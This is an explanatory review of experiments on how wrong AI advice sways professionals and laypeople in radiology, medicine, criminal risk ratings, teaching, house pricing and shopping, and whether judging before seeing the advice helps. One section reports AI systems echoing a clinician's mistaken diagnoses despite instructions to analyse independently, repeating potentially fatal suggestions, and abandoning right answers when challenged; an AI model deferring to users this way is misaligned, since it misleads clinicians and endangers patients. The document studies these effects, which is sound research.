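To separate the effect of wrong information from the effect of the AI label, researchers would need to give professionals the same cases with no advice, with advice labelled as a human colleague's, and with the same advice labelled as an AI's. Suppose they were right on 80 percent of cases without advice, 65 percent with wrong advice labelled as a colleague's, and 60 percent with the same wrong advice labelled as an AI's. The wrong information would then have lowered accuracy by 15 points, and the AI label by another 5. The advice would have to be right on most of the other cases, because people have little reason to follow an adviser that is usually wrong. The experiment would also have to be large, since even with more than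 1,300 teachers, the confidence interval for the effect of the AI label on harsh marks ran from 0.1 to 0.5 marks.

Such an experiment would still miss some of what makes AI advice different in practice, because a label can't reproduce a chatbot's fluency or the way one faulty system may give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

### How far experience and training protect

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) compared ten radiology residents in their first three years of training with ten in their fourth or fifth year who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. All the residents read 15 invented cases that ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either right or badly wrong. The residents then recommended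 what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine annual screening.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked aneurysms where there were none. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) had 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers look for abnormalities in images of arms and hands. The radiographers judged first and then saw the output of a real AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations.

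The table shows their results alongside those of Dratsch and colleagues for the least and most experienced groups in each study.

| Study | What the figures compare | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings with right advice, then with wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct recommendations with right advice, then with wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
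| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Scans rated unremarkable without AI, then with a false AI mark | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Correct diagnoses before wrong advice, then after it | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy less among more experienced people in all four studies, but the size of this difference varied widely. The advanced residents and the most experienced aneurysm readers were almost unaffected, while very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment still got more than half of the ratings wrong.

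The size of the AI's errors may explain part of this. In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the wrong risk estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents also read a written description of the findings, so they didn't have to spot anything in an image. An advanced resident who reads a description of a malignant lump and sees a low risk estimate has good reason to think the AI is wrong. A subtler error, or one about an ambiguous image, would be harder to catch.

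When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents who had classified the lesion correctly still followed the AI's error in their recommendation 19.4 percent of the time. The early-stage residents were most vulnerable on malignant cases, where their rate of correct recommendations fell from 92 to 48 percent.

Experience also affects how accurate an AI must be to be worth using. In the Rainey study, students gained 13.0 points when the AI was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so by the formula in the previous section they break even with an AI that is right about 42 percent of the time. Qualified radiographers gained 14.7 and lost 4.3, so they break even at about 23 percent. Both groups therefore did better on average with an AI that was right only 57 percent of the time. However, the losses were not statistically significant, and many participants read the images on a phone.

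*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest apparent protection against wrong advice, but its participants may have had little accuracy to lose. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, with and without an AI. The physicians benefited from the AI's help without being misled by its errors, according to the paper. Without AI, however, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time. If they did no better than that on the cases the AI got wrong, wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by more than 11.5 percentage points. The result is therefore weak evidence about specialists who are usually right.

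In the same project, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Without AI, they were right about 70 percent of the time, so their accuracy had much further to fall. When a language model explained the AI's answer, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points if the answer was right and fell by 21.1 if it was wrong. Without an explanation, it rose by 8.6 points with right answers and fell by 14.6 with wrong ones.

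Comparing physicians with medical students is fairer because both did the same task. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, reports that the students deferred more to wrong advice. The researcher attributes this to physicians' ability to test an argument against what they know, whereas less experienced users may treat the argument itself as evidence. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the people who deferred most were also the least accurate without AI. That fits his explanation, but deferring could also be sensible, since people who know little about skin disease have more reason to rely on a good AI.

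Researchers can't randomly assign experience, so experienced professionals may differ from novices in other ways as well. And in the labelling experiment, length of teaching experience made no significant difference to how much more teachers deferred to the AI than to a colleague. The extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree and those who felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Some of these differences between groups could be chance, but they don't support the hope that people who are comfortable with technology will be better at catching its errors.

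There is much less evidence on AI training than on experience. Physicians in the Qazi trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, but flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. Such training is therefore not sufficient protection. It may still have reduced the loss, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. Finding out would require randomly assigning physicians to take the course or not, then giving both groups the same flawed recommendations. The same research group has since run a trial of accuracy cues, which address the problem when physicians make a decision rather than beforehand.

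## The experiments that moved the AI's assessment before or after the verdict

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the timing of advice matters. In both, members of the public judged criminal defendants. One group saw an AI's rating of the defendant before giving their own judgement, and the other group saw the same rating afterwards.

The researchers suspected that a rating shown first acts as an anchor, so they expected people who judged first to be more accurate when the AI was wrong, and less likely to go along with it. When the rating was wrong, people's first judgements were more accurate if they had not yet seen it. But after seeing it, those who had judged first did little or no better than those who had seen the rating first.

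### One case, step by step

Each case began with a description of an alleged homicide, threat or trespass, followed by seven witness statements. All seven pointed the same way, towards guilt or towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. Participants then completed two steps:

- **The AI step.** The screen showed the AI's rating of the probability of guilt, either "high" or "low", above the confirm and modify buttons. Clicking "modify" opened a list with the options high, medium and low.
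- **The personal judgement.** On a separate screen, without the AI's rating, participants chose high, medium or low themselves.

The AI-first group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the human-first group did the reverse. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could choose when it was right. For example, if the witnesses suggested that a defendant was innocent, a rating of "low" was right and "high" was wrong.

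Screens like the one in RisCanvi don't include a request for a personal judgement. Agudo and colleagues added one for the AI-first group so that both groups answered the same questions, and told that group that this judgement would close the case.

The "medium" option also came from real risk tools. It let the researchers distinguish people who corrected a wrong rating from people who rejected it but couldn't settle on the opposite answer.

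### Experiment 1: three cases, one wrong rating

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 150 participants from Spain to the human-first group (74 people) or the AI-first group (76). Each participant judged three cases without knowing the AI's error rate. The AI was right on the first two cases and wrong on the third.

On the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2 percent of the human-first group gave the right answer in their personal judgement, compared with 36.8 percent of the AI-first group. On the first two cases, where the AI was right, 35.1 percent of the human-first group judged both correctly, compared with 63.2 percent of the AI-first group.

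These figures mostly measure the effect of advice, rather than which workflow is better. The human-first group gave their personal judgement before seeing the AI's rating of that case, whereas the AI-first group had just seen it. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 29 points, and right advice raised it. The 35.1 percent doesn't show that judging first lowers accuracy, because those people were about to see right advice and could still use it. Agudo and colleagues do not report how accurate they were after seeing it, so the experiment can't show whether judging first makes people fail to use good advice.

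A rough estimate of accuracy per case lets us compare the gain from right advice with the loss from wrong advice. If people were equally likely to be right on each of the first two cases, and their errors were independent, the human-first group was right about 59 percent of the time on each case and the AI-first group about 80 percent, a gain of about 20 points. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 29 points, so the AI would have to be right nearly 60 percent of the time for the gain to offset the loss. It was right on two of the three cases, so seeing its ratings probably raised average accuracy slightly.

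### What happened to the final decision

The fairer test of the two workflows is the AI step, where both groups had the AI's rating on the screen and had to confirm or modify it. These were the answers on the third case, when the rating was wrong:

| Answer at the AI step | Human-first group | AI-first group |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 32 people (43.2%) | 26 people (34.2%) |
| Medium | 32 people (43.2%) | 35 people (46.1%) |
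| Same as the AI's wrong rating | 10 people (13.5%) | 15 people (19.7%) |

The human-first group's final answers were right 9 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. Before seeing the AI's rating, 66.2 percent of this group had the right answer, but at least 17 of those 49 people gave it up after seeing the rating. Judging first protected their initial judgement from the AI, but their final judgement was the one that counted.

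Experiment 1 is compatible with judging first having a substantial benefit or none. With groups of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 points worse to 25 points better.

The AI-first group's results also suggest that asking people for a personal judgement after they have seen the AI's rating does little good. The group was right 34.2 percent of the time at the AI step and 36.8 percent of the time in the personal judgement that followed, when the rating they had read was no longer on the screen.

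### Few people copied the AI, but many moved to "medium"

Only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7 percent) complied with the wrong rating, either by confirming it or by clicking "modify" and choosing the same answer. That was too few for Agudo and colleagues to analyse whether judging first reduced compliance or whether trust in the AI affected it.

Yet 92 of the 150 got the case wrong at the AI step. The 67 people who neither answered correctly nor followed the AI must have chosen "medium", the only other option, and they account for almost three quarters of the errors.

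An institution that monitored only how often its officials repeat the AI's mistakes would miss all 67. It would see that five out of six people rejected a wrong rating and might conclude that human oversight was working. But an inmate whose file indicates a low risk could still face stricter conditions if rated "medium".

Some of these people may have been reasoning well. "Right" in this experiment means agreeing with the witnesses, and the defendants are fictional, so their guilt can't be checked. Participants who had seen the AI agree with the witnesses twice might sensibly have treated a later disagreement as further evidence and become less certain. Others may have chosen "medium" before they saw the AI's rating, since a third of the human-first group did not give the right answer even before seeing it. We therefore can't tell from the answers how much of the shift to "medium" was undue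 deference.

The experiment's 16.7 percent compliance rate is not directly comparable to the roughly 97 percent of RisCanvi ratings that officials reportedly confirm. The experiment counted compliance only when the AI was wrong, while the RisCanvi figure covers both right and wrong ratings.

### Experiment 2: nine cases and a finer scale

Agudo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and registered their plan in advance. Each participant judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong on three, though never on the first. The researchers removed the ambiguous witness statements, leaving five clear ones per case. They reasoned that if the AI could mislead people even when the verdict was obvious, the problem must be serious.

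Participants now gave their personal judgement on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high). The AI step kept its three options. The average personal judgements were as follows:

| Witnesses suggest | AI's rating | Human-first group (before seeing the rating) | AI-first group (after seeing the rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | High (wrong) | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | Low (wrong) | 79.8 | 70.8 |
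| Innocence | Low (right) | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilt | High (right) | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong ratings moved the average judgement by 9 or 10 points, and both differences were statistically significant. The averages still fell on the side that the witnesses supported. When the witnesses suggested innocence, the AI-first group's judgements were also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 22.5 instead of 15.2. This is consistent with the wrong rating moving some people a long way and others not at all.

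Correct ratings moved the average by only 2 to 3.5 points, and neither difference was significant. Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct advice may help less than it seems to, while wrong advice does harm.

The data support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. A combined test of the guilt and innocence cases found that the two groups' judgements differed when the AI was right (p = 0.022), in the direction of a small benefit. People also had little room to improve, because the cases were so clear. Someone who already puts the probability of guilt at 19 can move much further towards "high" than towards "low".

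The AI may have moved people a similar proportion of the way toward its answer whether it was wrong or right. If "low" means 0 and "high" means 100, the wrong ratings moved people 11 to 12 percent of the way from the human-first average to the AI's answer, and the right ratings moved them 11 to 16 percent. On this reading, wrong advice had a larger effect because it was further from what people would have thought anyway. Right advice would help more in harder cases, where people start nearer the middle.

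At the AI step, 31.3 percent of the human-first group and 29.5 percent of the AI-first group were right on all three cases with wrong ratings. The difference is close to zero. Its confidence interval runs from about 10 points worse to 13 points better for the human-first group, so the largest benefit it allows is smaller than in Experiment 1. The percentages are lower than in Experiment 1 partly because participants had to get three cases right instead of one.

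Compliance was also about equal, with 21.1 percent of the human-first group and 24.2 percent of the AI-first group giving the AI's wrong answer at least once. Another 122 people, or 47 percent of all participants, never gave the AI's wrong answer but missed at least one of the three cases, so they must have chosen "medium" at least once.

### Did the wrong rating change people's minds?

Agudo and colleagues interpret both experiments as showing that the human-first group judged well until it saw the wrong rating, and that its accuracy then fell to the other group's level. Experiment 1 shows that fall directly, because participants chose from the same three options before and after seeing the rating. Experiment 2 doesn't show it directly, because the scale changed between the two steps. A participant who put the probability of guilt at 65 and then chose "medium" may not have changed their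 mind. Experiment 2 does show that the two groups ended up about equally accurate.

In *Influencia de los algoritmos de inteligencia artificial en las decisiones humanas*, a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory (Álvarez Lafuente, 2025), 62 psychology students read seven witness statements about an alleged threat and rated the suspect's guilt from 0 to 10. Those who had read statements suggesting innocence gave an average rating of 4.03, and those who had read statements suggesting guilt gave 6.94. All the students were then told in one sentence that an algorithm had reached the opposite verdict, and they rated the suspect again on the same scale. Both groups moved towards the middle, which offset much of the effect of the witness statements, and their ratings no longer differed significantly.

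In a later experiment in the thesis, 148 students saw the witness statements and the algorithm's contradictory verdict in different orders, and gave a rating after each. The four groups' final ratings did not differ significantly, whichever they had seen first, which fits the finding that an early judgement does little to protect the final one. However, Álvarez Lafuente had reminded the students that witness statements alone are not enough to send someone to prison, and this may have encouraged ratings near the middle.

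### Limits of the design

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and only 12 of the 150 in Experiment 1 had any background in justice. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike when using such systems. But the results may not apply as well to professionals, because in the studies of radiologists and radiographers, experienced people usually lost less accuracy to wrong advice.

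The cases may also have been less obvious than the researchers intended. The cases in Experiment 1 came from ForenPsy, a bank of fictional witness statements. When 60 people classified each statement in the bank's first version as suggesting guilt or innocence, they agreed with the intended answer 83 percent of the time on average, according to Álvarez Lafuente. Álvarez, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *ForenPsy*, found 85 percent agreement among 300 people who classified statements from an enlarged version. But a statement can clearly suggest guilt without proving it, and a participant who thinks all seven statements suggest guilt may still consider "medium" the fair answer.

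Agudo and colleagues expect that more ambiguous cases would have produced more compliance. That seems likely, but wrong advice wouldn't necessarily have lowered accuracy more, because people would also have got more of those cases wrong without advice.

A bigger weakness is that no group worked without the AI. The human-first group's personal judgements approximate unaided accuracy, but by the third case these people had already seen two of the AI's ratings. The study also didn't have anyone answer the same case twice without advice, so some of the fall from 66.2 to 43.2 percent could come from answering again in a different format, although that alone seems unlikely to make so many people abandon a right answer.

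Vicente and Matute (2026) made such a comparison in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using a simulated medical task. Participants classified images of tissue samples, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors and some with no help. Those with the AI made more errors, even when the researchers had warned them that AI can be wrong. The task was different and the experiment did not vary the timing of the advice, but the result supports the view that the wrong advice itself causes the errors.

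Other evidence contradicts the result for final decisions. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. Both groups answered twice, choosing from the same options each time. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a right final answer were about 1.9 times as high among those who had judged first. The results may differ because Yan's participants had to choose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it, with no middle option such as "medium". Participants torn between their own answer and the AI's had to pick one, and those who had already written down an answer may have found it easier to keep.

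### The proposal for a second opinion

Agudo and colleagues propose reversing the roles, so that a person makes the decision and the AI gives a second opinion, warning of possible human error. If the two disagreed, a third party, such as an external auditor or a committee, would decide. They cite an argument that people find it harder to judge an algorithm's prediction than to make their own.

In Experiment 1, 49 people in the human-first group started with the right answer on the case that the AI got wrong, so they all disagreed with the AI. The proposal would send those disagreements to a third party. In the experiment, people had to settle them alone, and at least 17 of the 49 switched to a wrong answer.

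The researchers did not test the proposal, and it leaves important details open. If the AI's warning goes back to the first person, who may then revise the decision, the arrangement is an ordinary human-first workflow with an extra reviewer. The researchers' own results are a reason to keep the first answer fixed. The third party could also be misled by the AI if they read its opinion before forming their own, as in an AI-first workflow. The hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice* avoids this by hiding the AI's answer.

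The third party would also have a lot to do, because at the accuracy levels in Experiment 1, people and the AI would disagree on about half of all cases (roughly 40 percent of those the AI got right and at least 66 percent of those it got wrong). A more accurate AI and more skilled officials would disagree less often.

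## Does judging first help in other tasks?

In the mock court cases, people who judged first did well until they saw the AI's wrong rating, and then did little better than anyone else. Researchers have made similar comparisons with X-rays, medical diagnoses, house prices and online shopping. Judging first sometimes makes people follow the AI a little less, whether its advice is right or wrong. It has seldom changed average accuracy by much. In one trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better than those who judged first on the parts of the task that determine treatment.

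### Advice from other people

The question is older than AI advice. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) compared people who received advice before forming a view with people who received it afterwards. Later researchers adopted the judge-advisor system from this work. According to a summary of their findings by Schultze and colleagues (2019), people can partly tell good advice from bad, and advice generally improves their decisions, but they give too much weight to their own first opinion, so their weight of advice is too low.

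Early experiments found that judging before seeing an algorithm's advice had small or mixed effects. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes three, all with members of the public. Green and Chen (2019) studied predictions about defendants awaiting trial and found that people were marginally more accurate when they had to record their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Fogliato and other colleagues (2021) used a similar set-up and detected no difference between judging first and seeing the algorithm's prediction first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people who judged first relied less on wrong advice.

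### Radiologists who kept their first answers

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether professionals would behave the same way. They recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, and gave them 40 X-rays of dogs. For each X-ray, the radiologists marked 33 possible findings as present or absent. An AI system gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60 percent or higher.

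Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output next to the X-ray from the start (AI-first). The other eight marked all the findings before clicking a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then revise their answers (human-first). The researchers counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of at least ten radiologists who had labelled the same X-rays earlier.

| | AI-first | Human-first |
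|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Final answers that were right | 91% | 90% |
| Right answers when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The AI-first group agreed with the AI slightly more often, a statistically significant difference, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The accuracy figures also look better than they are, because 93 percent of the findings were absent and a radiologist could have scored 93 percent by marking every finding absent.

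The human-first group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, and they revised about 5 percent of the answers that conflicted with it. Their accuracy of 90 percent is therefore close to what it would have been without the AI.

This group would probably have been more accurate if they had revised more of their answers. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11 percent of findings. Each finding was either present or absent, so exactly one of the two answers was right whenever they differed. The AI was right on 94 percent of all findings and the group on 90 percent, so the AI must have been right in about two thirds of the disagreements.

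The AI-first group had the opposite problem. Findings with 59 and 60 percent confidence are almost the same, but only those at 60 percent got a flag. At 60 percent, the share of findings that radiologists reported jumped by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and by 11 in the human-first group. The human-first radiologists rarely changed an answer after seeing a flag, so most of their jump probably has another cause, such as real differences between the findings. The extra 13 points in the AI-first group are therefore a better estimate of the flag's influence than the full 24.

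Seeing the AI's advice first made less difference when a finding needed immediate care. When the AI flagged such a finding, 67 percent of the AI-first group's answers agreed with it, compared with 65 percent of the human-first group's. For other flagged findings, 76 percent of the AI-first group's answers agreed, compared with 65 percent of the human-first group's. Radiologists may have looked harder for dangerous conditions regardless of what the AI showed. However, Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results.

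Human-first radiologists did not take longer, but they gave the AI much lower ratings for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2). They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion after reporting a finding that the AI had not flagged (6 percent of the time, compared with 11). Disagreeing with the AI can be useful if it prompts someone to ask a colleague, even when they keep their own answer. All of these differences are uncertain because there were only 19 radiologists.

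### Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first

The best evidence against judging first comes from a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, which Everett, Bunning and colleagues reported in 2026 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

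The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse the case independently and then point out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group gave the AI the case and saw its analysis before answering. The 43 in the human-first group answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, gave the AI the case and their answers, and then kept or revised them.

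The AI-first group scored 85 percent and the human-first group 82 percent. The human-first group's initial answers, the baseline for physicians using only conventional resources, scored 75 percent. Both workflows therefore improved on working without AI. The adjusted difference between them was 3.0 points in favour of AI-first, but this could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first.

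On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These parts carry only 4 of the 19 points, but they matter most to a patient. The result should be read with caution because it was one of several secondary comparisons. The researchers also tested it case by case, although each physician contributed about four cases. Answers from the same physician tend to be similar, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

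Unlike the radiologists, the physicians who judged first made good use of the AI. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose by 14.9 points after they saw its analysis. They improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12. The difference may be due to the task. The physicians had only a few written answers to reconsider and a critique of each diagnosis, while the radiologists would have had to go back over a list of 33 findings.

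The AI-first physicians were slightly faster, averaging 631 seconds per case compared with 688 for the human-first physicians, though the difference could be due to chance. Excluding six human-first physicians who had not followed the instructions raised that group's average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant.

Everett and colleagues did not separately analyse the cases where the AI gave wrong advice, so the trial does not show how well either workflow protects physicians from it. A physician who copied the AI's answers would have scored about as well as the AI-first group, because the AI alone averaged 87 percent. The 8.9-point advantage could mean that seeing the AI first helped physicians reason, or that it made them defer more to an AI that was usually right.

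### When the AI anchors on the person

The two groups in this trial also received different advice. In the human-first group, the AI could read the physician's answers before it wrote its own analysis. The researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so.

To check, the researchers sampled 29 cases from each group. In the human-first sample, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time. For comparison, they checked analyses the AI had written for the AI-first group, without seeing any physician's answers, against human-first physicians' diagnoses of the same cases. All three diagnoses appeared in only 3 percent of those analyses. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent. The sample covered only two of the six cases, and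 the researchers planned the check after noticing the problem, but the difference in diagnoses, 14 matches out of 29 against one, is too large to blame on chance.

This undermines the purpose of a second opinion. A physician who has missed a diagnosis needs the AI to suggest it, and one who sees the AI agree may become more confident without learning anything. The same problem could also explain part of the AI-first group's advantage, since that group received an analysis that no physician had influenced.

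Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how much a clinician's view changes the AI's advice. They gave 61 published medical cases to eight language models, in 21 versions with different reasoning settings. Each version analysed each case alone, then with an expert's notes, and then with notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis.

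The expert's notes raised the models' chance of listing the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The notes contained that diagnosis, so some of this gain came from the models repeating it rather than reasoning better. The misleading notes lowered the chance by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o's fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. Newer models, especially those that reason for longer before answering, may therefore be less swayed by a physician's initial mistakes than the AI in the physicians' trial was.

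The misleading notes also contained poor suggestions for what to do next, some of which could have killed the patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11 percent.

A model that resists bad suggestions may also resist good ones. When Lopez and colleagues challenged the models' diagnoses, GPT-4o changed 100 percent of its wrong answers and 97 percent of its right ones. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering changed only 6 to 7 percent of their right answers, but they corrected only 26 to 28 percent of their wrong ones. The radiologists who judged first showed a similar resistance to good suggestions.

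Lopez and colleagues found that adding a statement that the clinician was unsure recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried it on, without reducing the benefit of expert notes. They also recommend that clinicians get the AI's analysis before sharing their own when a model is highly suggestible. A hospital could follow this advice and still have the physician judge first. It could send the AI only the case, hide its analysis until the physician had recorded an answer, and then show the two side by side.

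### House prices and product reviews

*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi's doctoral thesis, kept the advice the same whether people saw it before or after judging for themselves. About 40 people in the United Kingdom estimated the asking prices of 60 London homes from photographs and descriptions. They did the first 20 alone. For the other 40, they saw estimates from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, immediately for 20 homes and only after making their own estimate for the other 20.

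| | Average distance from the asking price | Average distance from the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | £125,411 | £128,771 |
| AI-first | £84,802 | £39,241 |
| Human-first | £79,004 | £44,342 |
| AI alone | £66,250 | – |

Introzzi had expected people to be more accurate when they saw the AI's estimate immediately. Estimates were slightly closer to the asking price when people judged first, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how closely people followed the AI. In both orders, the average distance between people's estimates and the AI's shrank by about two thirds, so recording an estimate first did not stop people from using the advice. Introzzi did not separate homes where the AI was accurate from homes where it was badly wrong.

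In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (September 2026) reported that order had a much larger effect on shoppers. They showed 278 people descriptions of four Amazon products, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. After each step, participants rated the product and their willingness to buy it on five-point scales. The researchers edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted the reviews.

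On average, an AI summary moved people's opinion of a product about 0.9 points in the summary's direction when they read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it after. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. Amazon puts its summary above the reviews, where this experiment suggests it has more influence.

That doesn't necessarily mean the shoppers anchored on the summary. People who saw it first had read only a product description, while the others had also read four reviews. Even a rational shopper would change their mind more when they knew less. Wang and colleagues measured the change immediately after each source, so we can't tell whether the two groups ended up with different opinions. We also can't tell whether either order led to better decisions, because there was no correct answer.

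However, the participants tended to underestimate the AI's influence. In about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their ratings more. They made the opposite mistake about 5 percent of the time. Asking officials whether an AI influenced them may therefore be unreliable.

### Why the results differ

A workflow that makes people follow advice less will look better in experiments where the advice is wrong more often. On the clearer X-ray findings, the AI-first group did 2 points better than the human-first group when the AI was right and 4 points worse when it was wrong. If those differences were exact, AI-first would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right more than 67 percent of the time. It would be about 1.6 points more accurate with an AI that is right 94 percent of the time, but 1 point less accurate with one that is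 right half of the time, even if the radiologists behaved the same way.

Judging first could also help a lot when the AI is wrong but barely change average accuracy. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of ten, and judging first raises accuracy by 10 points in those cases only. Average accuracy would rise by just 1 point. Everett and colleagues designed their trial to detect a 10-point difference in the overall score, so it could easily have missed such a benefit. Yan analysed misleading recommendations separately in the experiment with trainee teachers described in the previous section, and found that judging first helped in those cases.

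Results also depend on whether researchers score the first answer or the final one. In the Agudo experiments, judging first clearly improved only the answers people gave before seeing the AI's wrong rating. In the physicians' trial, judging first would have looked much worse if researchers had scored the first answers. Those answers scored 10 points lower than the AI-first group's, mostly because the physicians who gave them had not yet had the AI's help.

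A better test would give both groups identical advice, make some of it wrong, and report final accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a planned laboratory experiment that may come close. Participants will make repeated forecasts with a fallible AI, either seeing its advice first or making their own forecast first, with and without warnings about the AI's accuracy. Suffel has not yet reported results.

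A related trial, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), had finished collecting data but posted no results by early November 2026. It tests whether good advice makes people more likely to accept bad advice later. The trial recruited 102 people with leadership experience, about half of the planned number. One group received helpful AI advice on two business problems, while the other solved them alone. On a third problem, everyone answered first and then saw misleading advice to spend another $10 million on a failing project. Because everyone answered that problem before seeing the advice, the trial can't show whether judging first protects people from bad advice.

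### Is following AI advice anchoring at all?

Many of these researchers describe people who follow wrong AI advice as anchored. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, gave this idea a mathematical form. Suppose someone has to choose between two answers. Their model gives the odds that the person assigns to one answer over the other:

final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

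For a rational person, all three exponents equal 1. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as a β greater than 1, which means the person gives the AI's answer more weight than a rational person would.

For example, suppose an AI that is right 85 percent of the time predicts that a student will fail a class. Its answer favours failure by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. If the student's file favours a pass by 10 to 1, a rational person with no prior opinion predicts a pass, but a similar person with a β of 2 squares the AI's odds to about 32 to 1 and predicts a failure.

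Rastogi and colleagues suspected that people anchor on AI predictions because they lack time to adjust. They gave 47 online workers between 10 and 25 seconds to predict whether each student would pass, and showed them an AI prediction from the start. In eight of the 36 trials, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent of the time with 25. They rejected the other predictions only about 10 percent of the time, and extra time made little difference to that rate.

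Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that these participants had good reason to follow the AI. The researchers told them it was 85 percent accurate and chose practice examples that matched that figure. In the real trials, only 58 percent of the predictions that participants saw were right. Collins considers it unfair to call people biased for believing what the experimenters told them.

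The model supports this objection. Suppose the AI predicts a failure and the file favours a pass by 4 to 1. For someone who believes the AI is right 85 percent of the time, the combined odds still favour a failure by about 1.4 to 1, so following the AI is rational. If they knew it was right only 58 percent of the time, its prediction would favour a failure by only about 1.4 to 1 before counting the file, and they should predict a pass. Whether following the AI is a mistake therefore depends on what the person has reason to believe about its accuracy.

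Collins also points out that disagreement with the AI is a poor measure of how much people adjust from its answer. Someone who starts from the AI's answer and adjusts too little will often agree with it, but so will someone who defers to it unless they see a clear reason not to. The evidence for an effect of time is weak, since the confidence interval only just excluded zero.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave participants more time when the AI was less confident. Explaining this to participants helped them reject wrong predictions when the AI's confidence was low, but overall accuracy was about the same in all conditions. Collins notes that in the conditions where people rejected more wrong predictions, they also rejected more right ones. He thinks the more common problem is that people too often reject advice from an AI that is better than they are. The radiologists who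 judged first did this, keeping nearly all of their answers when the AI disagreed, although it was usually right.

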